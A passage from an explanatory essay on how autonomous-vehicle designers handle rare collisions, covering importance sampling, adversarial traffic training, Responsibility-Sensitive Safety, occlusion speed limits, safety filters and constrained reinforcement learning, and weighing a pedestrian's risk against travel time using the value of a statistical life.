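Bayesian statistics can give an unseen collision a nonzero probability, but only by assuming something about how likely collisions are before looking at the data. If we start by treating every collision probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a thousand passes without a collision give an estimate of one in 1,002. That happens to be almost exactly right for the van. If the true probability were one in 420 million, the same estimate would be about 400,000 times too high. With no collisions in the data, the estimate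 depends heavily on the starting assumption.

### The curse of rarity

The other remedy is to put the event into the training data. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why collecting more ordinary driving data is a poor way to do this. Each training example nudges the network's weights in some direction. Most examples contain nothing dangerous, so their nudges carry little information about safety and cancel out on average, but they still add noise. The rarer the informative examples are, the more this noise obscures their effect. Collecting ordinary driving data also means waiting a long time for each accident, as described earlier.

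Replacing the nudges from ordinary examples with zero provably leaves the average unchanged, as long as those nudges cancel out. If nudges are also about the same size in ordinary and dangerous examples, the remaining variance is at most the original variance multiplied by the fraction of examples that are dangerous. With one dangerous example in a million, the variance would fall by a factor of at least a million.

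Neither condition holds in the van example. In the earlier policy-gradient example, the crashes account for more than 99% of the variance, so discarding the uneventful passes would hardly reduce it. Those passes also contain the only evidence that keeping speed saves time, so a car trained without them would learn only that keeping speed can lead to a crash. Liu and Feng assume a safety-only objective, such as the crash rate, and they expect the condition on size to hold mainly early in training.

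They also warn against keeping only the crashes. The network needs near misses too, because it learns what to do by comparing drives that ended in a crash with drives in which the car narrowly avoided one. A drive that ends in a crash may also contain long stretches that had nothing to do with the crash.

Rarity also creates a problem with false alarms. If one moment in a million is dangerous and a detector wrongly flags one safe moment in a thousand, it produces about 1,000 false alarms for every real danger. Uber added its one-second delay because of false alarms like these.

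Liu and Feng suggest two other approaches. A system might use ordinary events to reason about rare ones, as people do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours. Or cities could make the rare events rarer, for example by installing roadside sensors to detect things that a car's own sensors miss. A camera on the far side of the van would detect the hidden pedestrian.

### Training on the critical moments

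Dense reinforcement learning discards uninformative data. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used it to train the simulated drivers around an automated car to expose the car's weaknesses quickly. The car's own policy was being tested and did not learn.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a later version of the method, which starts training in critical situations, cuts the uncritical ones out of each drive and joins up what remains. If a one-minute drive has 600 steps and only the 20 before a crash are critical, step-by-step updates have to carry the effect of the crash back through 20 steps instead of 600. Michigan Engineering (2023) gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment that is kept.

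The method assigns reward only to crashes and treats a situation as critical if the average of several existing value estimates for it is above zero. Those estimates must therefore already show roughly where the danger lies. If every estimate gives the approach to a parked van a value of exactly zero, the method will discard that situation.

Feng and colleagues found that safety testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster with their trained traffic than with ordinary simulated traffic. Dangerous events are far more common in such a test than on real streets, so the raw crash rate is much too high. To estimate the real rate, the tester has to correct for how often the test produced each event.

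### Sampling a collision 100 times too often

The correction is called importance sampling. Each outcome gets a weight:

weight = probability in the real world / probability in the simulator

Suppose the simulator makes a pedestrian step out in 10% of fast passes, compared with 0.1% on the real street. A thousand simulated passes then contain about 100 collisions. Each collision gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, and each uneventful pass a weight of 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11. The expected return of keeping speed is

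0.1 × 0.01 × (−5,000) + 0.9 × 1.11 × 10 = 4.99

which is the correct value. Without the weights, it would be 0.1 × (−5,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −491.

The weighted estimate is also much less noisy than one from natural driving. Its standard deviation per pass is about 18 instead of 158, so telling the two actions apart takes about 1,400 passes rather than 100,000. The simulator supplies the missing evidence about how bad a collision is, and the weights keep the network from learning the wrong probability of one.

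But the designers need the true probability to set the weights, and that is what was missing. If they believe it is 0.0001, the weighted average is 9.5 no matter how many collisions they simulate. They can use a simulator to see what happens when someone steps out, but they need data from real streets to know how often people do.

The weights also multiply along a trip, so if the simulator makes pedestrians step out more often than real ones do at each of 100 vans, the trip's weight is the product of 100 weights. These products vary so widely that about 31,000 simulated trips count as one ordinary trip by the usual measure of effective sample size. Liu and Feng note that this is why most earlier tests based on importance sampling handled only short scenes with few road users. Changing the traffic only at a few critical moments keeps most of the weights at 1.

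Adding simulated collisions does little for a quantile network unless the team also adds quantiles or leaves the collision probability too high. If the simulated data raises that probability to 10%, 20 of QR-DQN's 200 quantiles represent collisions. Correct weights bring the probability back to 0.1%, which is again too low for even the lowest quantile to represent.

### False probabilities or chosen caution?

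The uncorrected figure of −491 equals the CVaR of keeping speed at α = 0.01, because CVaR at that level also multiplies the collision probability by 100. A team that oversamples collisions 100-fold and omits the weights therefore makes its car as cautious beside the van as one that uses CVaR at α = 0.01. If the team chose the factor deliberately, this seems no worse than choosing α.

Oversampling becomes harmful when different dangers get different factors. Suppose the car can pass close to the van, with a 0.0001 probability of hitting a pedestrian, or swing wide, with a 0.001 probability of a head-on collision, and the penalty is 5,000 for both. If the team oversamples hidden pedestrians 100-fold but leaves oncoming traffic alone, the network will estimate the probability of hitting a pedestrian at 0.01, and the car will swing wide even though that is ten times as likely to cause a collision.

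Training sets built to a fixed recipe are prone to this error. If every kind of rare scene makes up an equal share of the data, an event with a probability of one in a thousand and another of one in a million look equally likely. Applying a risk measure afterwards distorts the result further. If the network predicts that 10% of fast passes end in a collision, CVaR at 1% is stuck at −5,000.

Oversampling distorts what the network learns when the team adds more pedestrians behind vans that look the same. Adding more parked vans gives the network more practice with vans without distorting anything, as long as pedestrians appear behind them at the natural rate.

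Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, oversampled in both ways at once. They let an expert program take over whenever their simulated car was about to make a serious mistake, and they drew 20% of the later training samples from those episodes. The network learned mostly by imitation, so the samples from the takeover itself simply gave it more examples of what to do in a difficult situation. But they also labelled the second before each takeover with a warning about what was coming. The network's input during that second doesn't show how it will end, so oversampling only the cases that went wrong trains the network to predict trouble more often than it occurs.

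That may be what a designer wants. The trained system's average time to collision was about 12% longer than that of the system it was based on, and its driving score rose from 84.8 to 89.7. But it seems better to learn true probabilities where they are known and put the caution into the penalty or the risk measure, where others can inspect it. Where nobody knows the true probability, there are no correct weights, and a deliberate overestimate is defensible if the team records how large it is.

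### Traffic that learns to cause trouble

Instead of choosing the rare events by hand, a team can train an opponent to find them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, in which an attacker controls another road user and the car learns to cope. The two take turns to train. The attacker aims for

probability of a path ∝ natural probability × exp(−J / τ)

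where J is the return that the car would get if the other road user took that path. Paths that hurt the car become more likely, and paths that no real driver would take stay unlikely. A small τ (tau) makes the attacker more ruthless.

If the attacker controlled the pedestrian behind the van, a τ of 1,000 would raise the collision probability from 0.1% to about 13%. In its idealised form, training against such an attacker is equivalent to maximising the exponential utility described earlier, with λ = −1/τ, so it is also a form of chosen caution. As with CVaR, a path with a natural probability of zero keeps a probability of zero. The attacker starts from a generator trained on ordinary traffic, so it can make unlikely paths more likely but cannot add paths that the generator is unable to produce.

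The experiments replayed scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a simulator. The table shows how often cars crashed after different kinds of training, averaged over six learning methods. The last column averages five test sets, four of which contain attacks.

| Training traffic | Crashes in replayed traffic | Crashes, all test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 20.9% | 32.0% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 28.7% |
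| CAT, an earlier adversarial method | 18.3% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0, attacker does not learn | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0, attacker learns | 15.9% | 24.0% |

Training against attacks reduced crashes even in replayed traffic that contained no attacks. The share of the route that the cars completed in that traffic also rose, from 69% to 74%, so they were not avoiding crashes by staying still. Training worked less well with an attacker that always chose the worst path than with one that kept some variety, probably because the first attacker overwhelmed the car before the car had learned much.

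The researchers also prove that the return in real traffic is at least the return against the attacker minus a term that grows with the difference between the attacker's behaviour and natural behaviour. With γ at 0.99, that term is about 140 times the largest possible value, multiplied by the square root of the difference. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing unless the attacker behaves practically like ordinary traffic, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

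### Pedestrians who learn alongside the car

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a car together with 12 simulated pedestrians that learn when to go and when to wait. Each pedestrian also has a hidden tendency to cross away from the crosswalk, so the car meets the kind of pedestrian that Uber's software left out.

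Including jaywalkers in training was not enough to make the car anticipate them. It averaged 5.4 m/s within three metres of someone on a crosswalk, but 8.1 m/s within three metres of a jaywalker, close to its maximum of 8.3. Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings and 62% of collisions, so a jaywalker was about 11 times as likely to be hit per crossing as someone on a crosswalk. Yet when the researchers removed jaywalking, the car still collided in 15% of drives, compared with 16% at the normal rate, so jaywalking cannot have caused 62% of the collisions.

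Joint training cut collisions from 20% to 14%, but part of that improvement belongs to the pedestrians:

| Car | Pedestrians who never wait | Pedestrians who learned to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with scripted pedestrians | 20% | 16% |
| Trained jointly | 16% | 14% |

The jointly trained car collided in 16% of drives instead of 20% when tested with the same pedestrians who never wait. With 500 drives per condition, chance could explain a good part of that difference. The pedestrians' patience reduced collisions by just as much, but a car company cannot train real pedestrians to wait for its cars.

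### From the simulator to the road

Companies can now generate rare scenes in far more detail. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. This makes rare events much easier to depict, but someone still has to think of the event, or find a way to search for it, and decide how often it should occur. Waymo illustrated the system with examples but gave no figure for how much it reduces crashes.

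There is little evidence that practice with simulated danger makes a car safer on real roads. None of the five systems that Aryan and colleagues compare, including their own, has been evaluated in the real world. Feng and colleagues drove a real automated car on test tracks while augmented reality supplied the dangerous traffic. Their work supports using simulated danger to test a car, but their car did not learn from it.

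The ADV-0 experiments offer some indirect evidence. The researchers searched real recordings for rare scenes, such as ones where two road users came within 0.4 seconds of colliding, and kept these out of training. When other traffic could react to the car, cars trained on replayed recordings had a near-miss rate of 90%, compared with 63% for cars trained with ADV-0. The scenes came from real roads, so the skill was not specific to scenes the attacker generated, although the driving still took place in a simulator.

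Uber's changes after the Tempe crash come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The company let its software predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and made it keep a person's earlier positions when their classification changed. It then reran the crash in simulation. The NTSB reports that the new software would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact, preventing the crash. This shows that the engineers had fixed the case they studied, but it doesn't show which other cases they had missed.

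Developers can at least estimate the missing frequencies from real driving, without waiting for collisions. People step out from behind parked vehicles far more often than cars hit them, and a fleet's cameras can record each instance. If someone stepped out once in every 100,000 times a car passed a parked vehicle, ten million passes would contain about 100 instances, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Developers could then use a simulator to work out how many of those encounters would end in a collision at each speed.

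## Should collisions be ruled out by fixed limits instead of weighed?

To weigh a collision, designers need to estimate how often people step out from behind parked vehicles. They could instead give the car a rule, such as never passing a parked van too fast to stop for someone who might be behind it. A car that follows this rule slows down whether pedestrians step out once in a thousand passes or once in 420 million.

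Some people favour fixed limits on moral grounds, because they refuse to trade any risk to someone's life for a few seconds of travel time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give more practical reasons. They want automated cars to cause at most one death per billion hours, a thousandth of their estimate for human drivers. A company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate that rate, and start again after every software change. They also doubt that the public would accept a child's death just because the company's cars have half as many accidents as human drivers. After a death, people want to know the reason, and investigators can check whether a car followed a written rule.

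### Learned aims and a planner that does not learn

In their 2016 work on merging, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the driving policy into two parts. One is a neural network that outputs goals, which they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for every other vehicle. The label specifies whether the car should give way to that vehicle, go ahead of it, or keep clear of it.

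A program that does not learn then searches for the best path over the next second, described by ten positions a tenth of a second apart. It adds up penalties for missing the target speed, being in the wrong part of the road, and ignoring the labels. For example, a car that gives way should reach the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. The program can trade these preferences against one another, but it discards any path that leaves the roadway or comes close to where another vehicle is expected to be at about the same time, however low the path's total penalty.

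The network still learns from expected reward, but its reward no longer needs an enormous accident penalty, which avoids the extreme variance described earlier. The team tried the design on a double merge, where cars from each side have to cross to the other. They call this a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software and did not compare the design with other methods.

The limits in this design depend on predictions about other vehicles. A pedestrian hidden behind a van has no predicted position, so these limits alone would let the car pass the van at full speed.

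### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The 2017 paper replaces such predictions with the worst behaviour that designers consider reasonable. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and automated driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car with others on all sides cannot stop them from hitting it. They aim for an automated car that never causes an accident.

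RSS turns four common-sense rules into mathematics: keep a safe distance from the car ahead, leave room at the sides, don't insist on right of way, and be careful where something blocks the view. The safe distance behind another car is

d = [v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)]₊

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a during that time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max from the start. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

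Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. If the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the safe distance is 25.7 metres. If designers assume that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to 21 metres. The model doesn't determine which assumption is right, and the authors want regulators to set these values.

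If the distances ahead and to the side both become unsafe, the car must respond within ρ, for instance by braking at b_min or harder. The paper proves that there are no collisions if all road users respond properly. A child who runs into the road has not responded properly, so the proof does not cover the most important case beside the van.

When a car's view is blocked, a 2018 revision of RSS requires the car to allow for a road user in any hidden position, moving at any reasonable speed. But the revision also lets the car assume that a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle will not jump out.

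*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter test in Mobileye's other documents. A car that hits a pedestrian emerging from a hidden area is free of responsibility only if it stopped accelerating once the pedestrian was visible and its average speed from then until the impact was lower than the pedestrian's. To pass this test, a car may have to drive past hidden areas at under 10 km/h before anyone appears. Graubohm and colleagues find Mobileye's statements contradictory, because the company also says that slowing down for everyone who might emerge is too defensive.

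### How fast can the car pass the van?

Graubohm and colleagues calculate a speed limit for almost exactly the parked-van example. If the car reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a, it can stop within a distance s as long as its speed is below

v = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

If a car has a reaction time of 1 second and brakes at 6.5 m/s², which ordinary cars can achieve on most surfaces, its speed limit is 39 km/h when it is 20 metres from the point where someone could step into its path. The limit is 24 km/h at 10 metres, 14 km/h at 5 metres and 3.4 km/h at 1 metre.

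The car doesn't need to stop if it will pass that point before the pedestrian gets there. Suppose the gap between the car and the van is d and the pedestrian moves at speed w, so that they need d/w seconds to cross the gap. A car at a steady speed can then always either stop in time or pass first if

v ≤ 2a(d/w − t)

This ignores the pedestrian's width and the exact position of the car's sensors, and someone could still walk into the side of the car. The table gives the highest steady speed under different assumptions.

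| Assumptions | 1 m gap | 2 m gap | 3 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.6 m/s, reaction in 1 s | none | 12 km/h | 41 km/h |
| Walking at 1.6 m/s, reaction in 0.5 s | 6 km/h | 35 km/h | 64 km/h |
| Child running at 10 km/h, reaction in 0.5 s | none | 10 km/h | 27 km/h |
| Walking at 1.6 m/s, reaction in 0.5 s, braking at 1 m/s² on ice | 1 km/h | 5 km/h | 10 km/h |

"None" means that no steady speed is safe, because the pedestrian crosses the gap before the car has reacted. The size of the gap matters as much as any other factor in the table, which suggests that a car should slow down and, if oncoming traffic allows, also move away from the van.

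In a simulation with a large camper van and a 1-metre gap, the limit began to slow the car about 20 metres before the van and briefly fell below 1 m/s. It rose again once a sensor at the car's front corner had a line of sight past the van. Graubohm and colleagues then simulated a narrow street with three such vans, a 0.325-metre gap and a posted limit of 30 km/h. The car took 29.1 seconds to drive the stretch instead of 16.8, and it braked almost to a standstill before each van, which would be very uncomfortable for passengers.

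With icy roads, slow reactions and pedestrians running at sprinting speed, the journey took 76 seconds and the limit fell to 0.0064 m/s, or about 23 metres an hour. Mobileye similarly found that allowing for the fastest possible pedestrian would keep a car below 1 m/s even 5 metres from parked vehicles, a distance a sprinter covers in about half a second.

This objection is strong against ruling out every collision, but weaker against fixed limits in general. A limit based on walking speed would add little travel time on streets with a 3-metre gap. On narrow streets, cities could remove parking spaces where children are likely to cross. Graubohm and colleagues suggest either changing the streets this way or agreeing publicly that some of these collisions will remain.

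### Replacing unsafe actions while driving

A safety filter enforces a limit like this on a learned policy. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines it as a mechanism that monitors the system and changes intended actions when it detects a risk. Most filters leave an action unchanged if it keeps the safety margin above a minimum, and otherwise replace it entirely with a fallback such as braking.

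A filter can also make the learned policy worse. Suppose a filter stops the car in time whenever a pedestrian steps out during training. The network then never experiences a collision, and unless the reward counts the emergency stop, it learns that keeping speed always returns +10. It will approach every van at full speed, so only the filter will brake for pedestrians. Passengers will get frequent hard braking, and if the road is icier than the filter's designers assumed, the filter may brake too late. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) similarly warns that frequent intervention may make a policy depend too much on the external controller.

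The usual reply is that training should penalise interventions, as Kamran and colleagues did for actions that failed their safety check. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots with the same filter that they will use afterwards, so that they learn to avoid unnecessary interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that, in a vehicle example, the filter corrected the learner heavily at first and less as training went on. The filter also sped up learning, though early drives still ended when the car strayed too far from its path. *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) goes further and trains a driving policy partly on predictions of how much it will need the filter.

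This also helps with rare events. A filter that assumes a pedestrian may be hidden intervenes whenever the car approaches a van too fast, even if nobody is there. The network therefore gets a signal on every such pass instead of one in a thousand.

### Capping the expected number of collisions

Much of the research called safe reinforcement learning takes a different approach. It keeps collisions out of the reward and counts them as a separate cost. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays below a cap b. The standard method maximises

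expected return − λ × (expected cost − b)

and raises λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, while the cost is above the cap. In effect, λ is a collision penalty that training adjusts automatically.

This is a limit on an average rather than a hard limit. Suppose designers cap collisions at one per 2,000 vans passed. Keeping speed causes one per 1,000, so the best policy within the cap is to keep speed past half the vans, chosen at random, and slow down for the rest. The multiplier settles at 5,990, the collision penalty at which the two actions have equal expected reward. A cap of zero would rule out keeping speed, but training has to estimate the collision rate from experience. If the car keeps speed for 1,000 passes without a collision, the estimate is zero and keeping speed appears to satisfy even that cap.

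A cap of one collision per million passes is still easier to discuss in public than a penalty of 5,990 points.

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several such methods on simulated roads not used in training. Each collision or lane departure added 1 penalty point. PPO, a standard method without a cap, averaged 15.25 points per drive and reached its destination 71% of the time. Adding a cap and a multiplier lowered the average to 2.56 points. The success rate was 63%, but it varied so much between test groups that the drop may be due to chance.

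Hu and colleagues' own method adds a second constraint, which uses a network to check whether each short stretch of driving stays within safe conditions. Its results were much better, with 91% success, but it still averaged 1.31 collisions or lane departures per drive. The second constraint also works through a multiplier, so it discourages unsafe stretches without forbidding them.

DSAC-H, described in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), trains one network to predict the distribution of the return and another to predict the distribution of a separate safety cost. It uses only the means of both distributions, so the worst outcomes get no extra weight.

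The new part of the method is how it updates the policy. One gradient points toward more reward and another toward less cost, and they often conflict. DSAC-H starts from a weighted sum of the two. It then searches within a set distance of that sum for the direction that most improves whichever objective would gain less.

DSAC-H formally requires the expected cost to be no more than zero, but in practice it balances safety against progress. Part of the cost is positive whenever another vehicle is close ahead, so no policy can meet the limit in traffic. The weight on the cost also stays at 1 instead of rising when the car violates the limit. A collision adds 100 to the cost and leaving the permitted area adds 400, which is an odd ranking for a system meant to put safety first.

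The DSAC-H car had no collisions in 50 new simulated scenarios covering 600 km. At 95% confidence, this rules out only collision rates above about one per 200 km, and vehicles on real roads crash far less often than that. During training, DSAC-H collided less and reached its destination more often than the same method without the safety cost.

### Ranking safety first

A third design ranks actions by safety and uses speed only to break ties, so no gain in speed can make up for a loss of safety. This ranking violates the continuity axiom described earlier, under which a small enough risk is always worth taking for some benefit.

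If the ranking is strict, a one-in-a-billion difference in collision probability settles the choice. A parked car is nearly always safer than a moving one, so the car would hardly ever set off. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues warn of this in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (March 2026) and treat two actions as tied if they differ by less than a tolerance.

The Pr-IQN method ranks five objectives: safety, risk (mainly keeping a good distance from others), lane keeping, progress and comfort. One network predicts a separate return distribution for each objective. To compare actions on one objective, the method builds an ideal distribution from the best return that any action offers at each quantile, then scores each action by its 1-Wasserstein distance from that ideal. It discards actions that are clearly worse on safety and uses the next objective only to decide between actions that are still tied.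 The car picks at random from the actions that remain after the last objective.

The researchers tested the method in the CARLA simulator, at junctions that had no traffic lights and did not appear in training. IQN, the comparison method, learned from a weighted sum of the same objectives. Each cell gives the share of drives with a collision, followed by the share that succeeded.

| Method | Half traffic | Three-quarters | Full traffic |
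|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, weighted sum | 24.8%, 73.7% | 47.2%, 51.3% | 53.8%, 43.4% |
| Separate objectives, averaged | 40.3%, 59.4% | 61.7%, 37.4% | 60.4%, 39.1% |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5%, 81.6% | 31.4%, 67.9% | 35.3%, 63.7% |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7%, 76.3% | 40.3%, 58.0% | 51.2%, 45.5% |
| Pr-IQN with CVaR, tolerance 0.4 | 44.8%, 51.8% | 69.2%, 27.5% | 73.8%, 22.4% |

Ranking the objectives and using a smaller tolerance both clearly improved the results. Comparing actions by CVaR instead of by the whole distribution made them much worse. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to the information CVaR discards, but the choice of tolerance may also have contributed, since a tolerance that suits one kind of score may not suit another. Putting safety first doesn't help if the network misjudges which action is safer, and even the best versions collided in about a third of drives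 in full traffic.

The tolerance also means that someone must again decide how small a risk the car may ignore. In the van example, suppose the safety objective is 0 for a safe pass and negative for a collision, and the network predicts both actions perfectly. Pr-IQN rescales all the predicted returns to a standard deviation of 1 before comparing them. If it does so across both actions together, keeping speed and slowing down differ on safety by only about 0.045, well within the tolerance of 0.2. The two actions then tie on safety, and unless the risk objective separates them, the car keeps its speed because that brings more progress. The safety difference would exceed the tolerance only if the collision probability rose to about 2%. A larger collision penalty would not change this, because the rescaling cancels it out.

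### What developers have disclosed

Waymo's post *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (December 2025) describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the paths its learned driving model generates. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, presented the post as an attempt to build trust after the company's cars had killed pets.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, adds that the layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. This resembles a safety filter, but Waymo also calls the layer AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. It therefore differs from the 2016 design, whose safety component did not learn.

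Neither post explains what the layer assumes about people the car cannot see, how often it intervenes, or what the car then does. If the layer was running in Santa Monica in January 2026, it allowed 17 mph (27 km/h) past a queue of cars near a school. With a half-second reaction time and a child running at 10 km/h, that speed would require a gap of about 3 metres between the robotaxi and the queue, but the actual gap is not public.

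Mobileye has published its formulas but leaves regulators to set the numbers in them. NVIDIA has described its Safety Force Field, which is meant to adjust the car's speed and position as if every hidden area contained road users. According to Graubohm and colleagues, NVIDIA has not disclosed the assumptions behind it. I found no robotaxi company that publishes its reward function or other training objective, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a car's caution comes from training and how much from its fixed limits.

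### Choosing which rare events to ignore

A fixed limit guarantees safety only while its assumptions hold. A car that can always stop for someone walking at 1.6 m/s may still hit a child who runs, a cyclist, or someone who jumps out of a parked van. The guarantee also depends on the car classifying people correctly. Uber's software in Tempe never classified the woman it hit as a pedestrian, so a rule about pedestrians might not have protected her.

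Designers who assume that pedestrians move no faster than 1.6 m/s therefore accept collisions with faster ones, much as designers who choose a penalty of 5,000 decide how many fast passes are worth one collision. But anyone can read the speed assumption and object to it. A parent who could hardly say whether 5,000 is the right penalty can say whether a car near a school should allow for running children.

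Official tests already contain assumptions of this kind. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, tests emergency braking with a child dummy that emerges from behind a parked vehicle at 5 km/h. EU rules for approving automated cars use the same speed for pedestrians, although even young children can run twice as fast. The EU also requires a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area. Graubohm and colleagues think this is physically impossible in some cases because the pedestrian appears too close to the car. Neither set of tests specifies how fast a car should approach a parked van when nobody is in sight.

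Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not make these choices alone. They add that measuring the risk that remains under a speed limit requires data on how often people step out of hidden areas. A car can follow a fixed limit without this data, but the people who set the limit need it to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

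## How much should a small chance of killing a pedestrian count?

Whether a remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on what removing it would require. Beside the parked van, it would take a few seconds of a passenger's time. Designers decide how much risk to accept to save that time, whether they set a collision penalty, choose an α for CVaR or assume a top speed for pedestrians.

Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that this choice of objectives matters more than the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom to kill when someone must die. A car will rarely have to choose between certain deaths, but it trades small risks against time and comfort on every street.

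### The price of five seconds

Governments already weigh small risks of death against money when they decide which roads to improve. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If a million people would each pay $13.70 to lower their risk by one in a million, the value is $13.7 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death.

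That is the US figure in 2024 dollars, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year. The figure in 2025 dollars is $14.2 million. For time, the US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis for the BUILD Discretionary Grant Program* (2026) uses $21.80 per person per hour, also in 2024 dollars. Delaying one passenger by five seconds therefore costs

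$21.80 × 5 / 3,600 = $0.030

and the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a death by at least

$0.030 / $13,700,000 = 2.2 in a billion

With the department's average of 1.52 people per car, the threshold is 3.4 in a billion. Caltrans, California's transport department, values an hour at $16.45 in 2021 dollars, which would lower the threshold by about a quarter.

These figures imply a far larger penalty than the van example uses. If the 6 points the car loses by slowing down represent five seconds of one passenger's time, a penalty of 5,000 points is equivalent to valuing a pedestrian's life at about $25. CVaR at 1% raises that to about $2,500. To match the official value, designers would have to raise the penalty to 2.7 billion points or lower α to about two in a million. With a penalty that large, a risk-neutral car would slow down for risks far smaller than the example's one in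 a thousand.

But it would not slow down for every van. The rough estimate of one in 420 million per pass included injuries, and the same assumptions put the risk of death alone at about one in five billion. At the official values, removing that risk entirely is worth less than half a second of one passenger's time. Counting injuries would justify a longer delay, and so would a higher risk, for example beside a school. Deaths alone would justify a five-second delay only if the risk were about 11 times this rough average.

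The same arithmetic can show whether a fixed limit is worth the delay it causes. In the simulation by Graubohm and colleagues, a speed limit based on the car's view of the road added 12.3 seconds to a drive past three vans. For one passenger, that delay is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death per 184 million drives down the street.

### Objections to pricing a life

One objection is that the person who gains the time isn't the person at risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people take safety into account when they choose jobs and products. Someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has accepted the risk in exchange for money, but a pedestrian behind a van hasn't agreed to any risk and gains nothing when the passenger saves five seconds. That is a good reason to give the pedestrian's risk more weight than the official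 figure does, although it doesn't establish how much more.

Others object to adding up small benefits at all. At the official values, one death is equivalent to about 628,000 hours of travel time, or 72 years, so the calculation treats saving 450 million passengers five seconds each as roughly equal to saving a life. Someone may reasonably think that no number of five-second savings justifies a death. Roff likewise warns that the values at stake may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them.

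This view is hard to reconcile with accepting ordinary traffic. A city that allows 30 mph instead of 20 mph on a street accepts some additional deaths for shorter journeys, even if nobody calculates how many deaths it accepts per hour saved. People who refuse to set such a figure still make the trade, but they can decide it by other means, such as a vote on the speed limit.

The department also adjusts the official value for prices and real incomes, and it has risen from $9.1 million in 2012 dollars to $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. A company that calculated a value for each country in the same way would give pedestrians in poorer countries less protection, which many people would find unacceptable.

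In practice, nobody can measure whether slowing down lowers the chance of a death by two in a billion or two in ten billion. The calculation is still useful for finding penalties that are wrong by a factor of a million.

### When caution does harm

Extra caution can also endanger people. A car that brakes hard for an empty space behind a van may cause a rear-end collision. A car that waits too long can block an ambulance or tempt other drivers into risky overtaking. One respondent to a British consultation warned that very cautious automated cars might make human drivers more aggressive, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026).

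Delays may also lead passengers to switch to a more dangerous way of travelling. Suppose a robotaxi is half as likely as a human-driven car to be involved in a death. At the US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, each five-mile trip that moves from the robotaxi to a human driver adds about 27 in a billion to the chance of a death. That cancels the benefit of about 12 slow-downs that each remove 2.2 in a billion. So if passengers switch for more than one such trip for every 12 slow-downs, the slow-downs cause more deaths than they prevent.

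We don't know how much robotaxis reduce deaths. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Average American traffic would cause fewer than one death over that distance, so the result is evidence only about injuries.

An expected-harm calculation can in principle include all these harms. A reward function that penalises only the car's own collisions leaves out the harm from trips that passengers make some other way. A company that counts only the crashes its cars are to blame for would also ignore most rear-end crashes, since the driver behind is usually responsible.

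### Who should bear the risk?

People who agree on the total harm may still disagree about how to share it. Suppose the car can either pass close to the van, which gives a hidden pedestrian a 5-in-a-billion chance of dying and the passenger none, or swing out toward a wall, which gives each of them a 3-in-a-billion chance.

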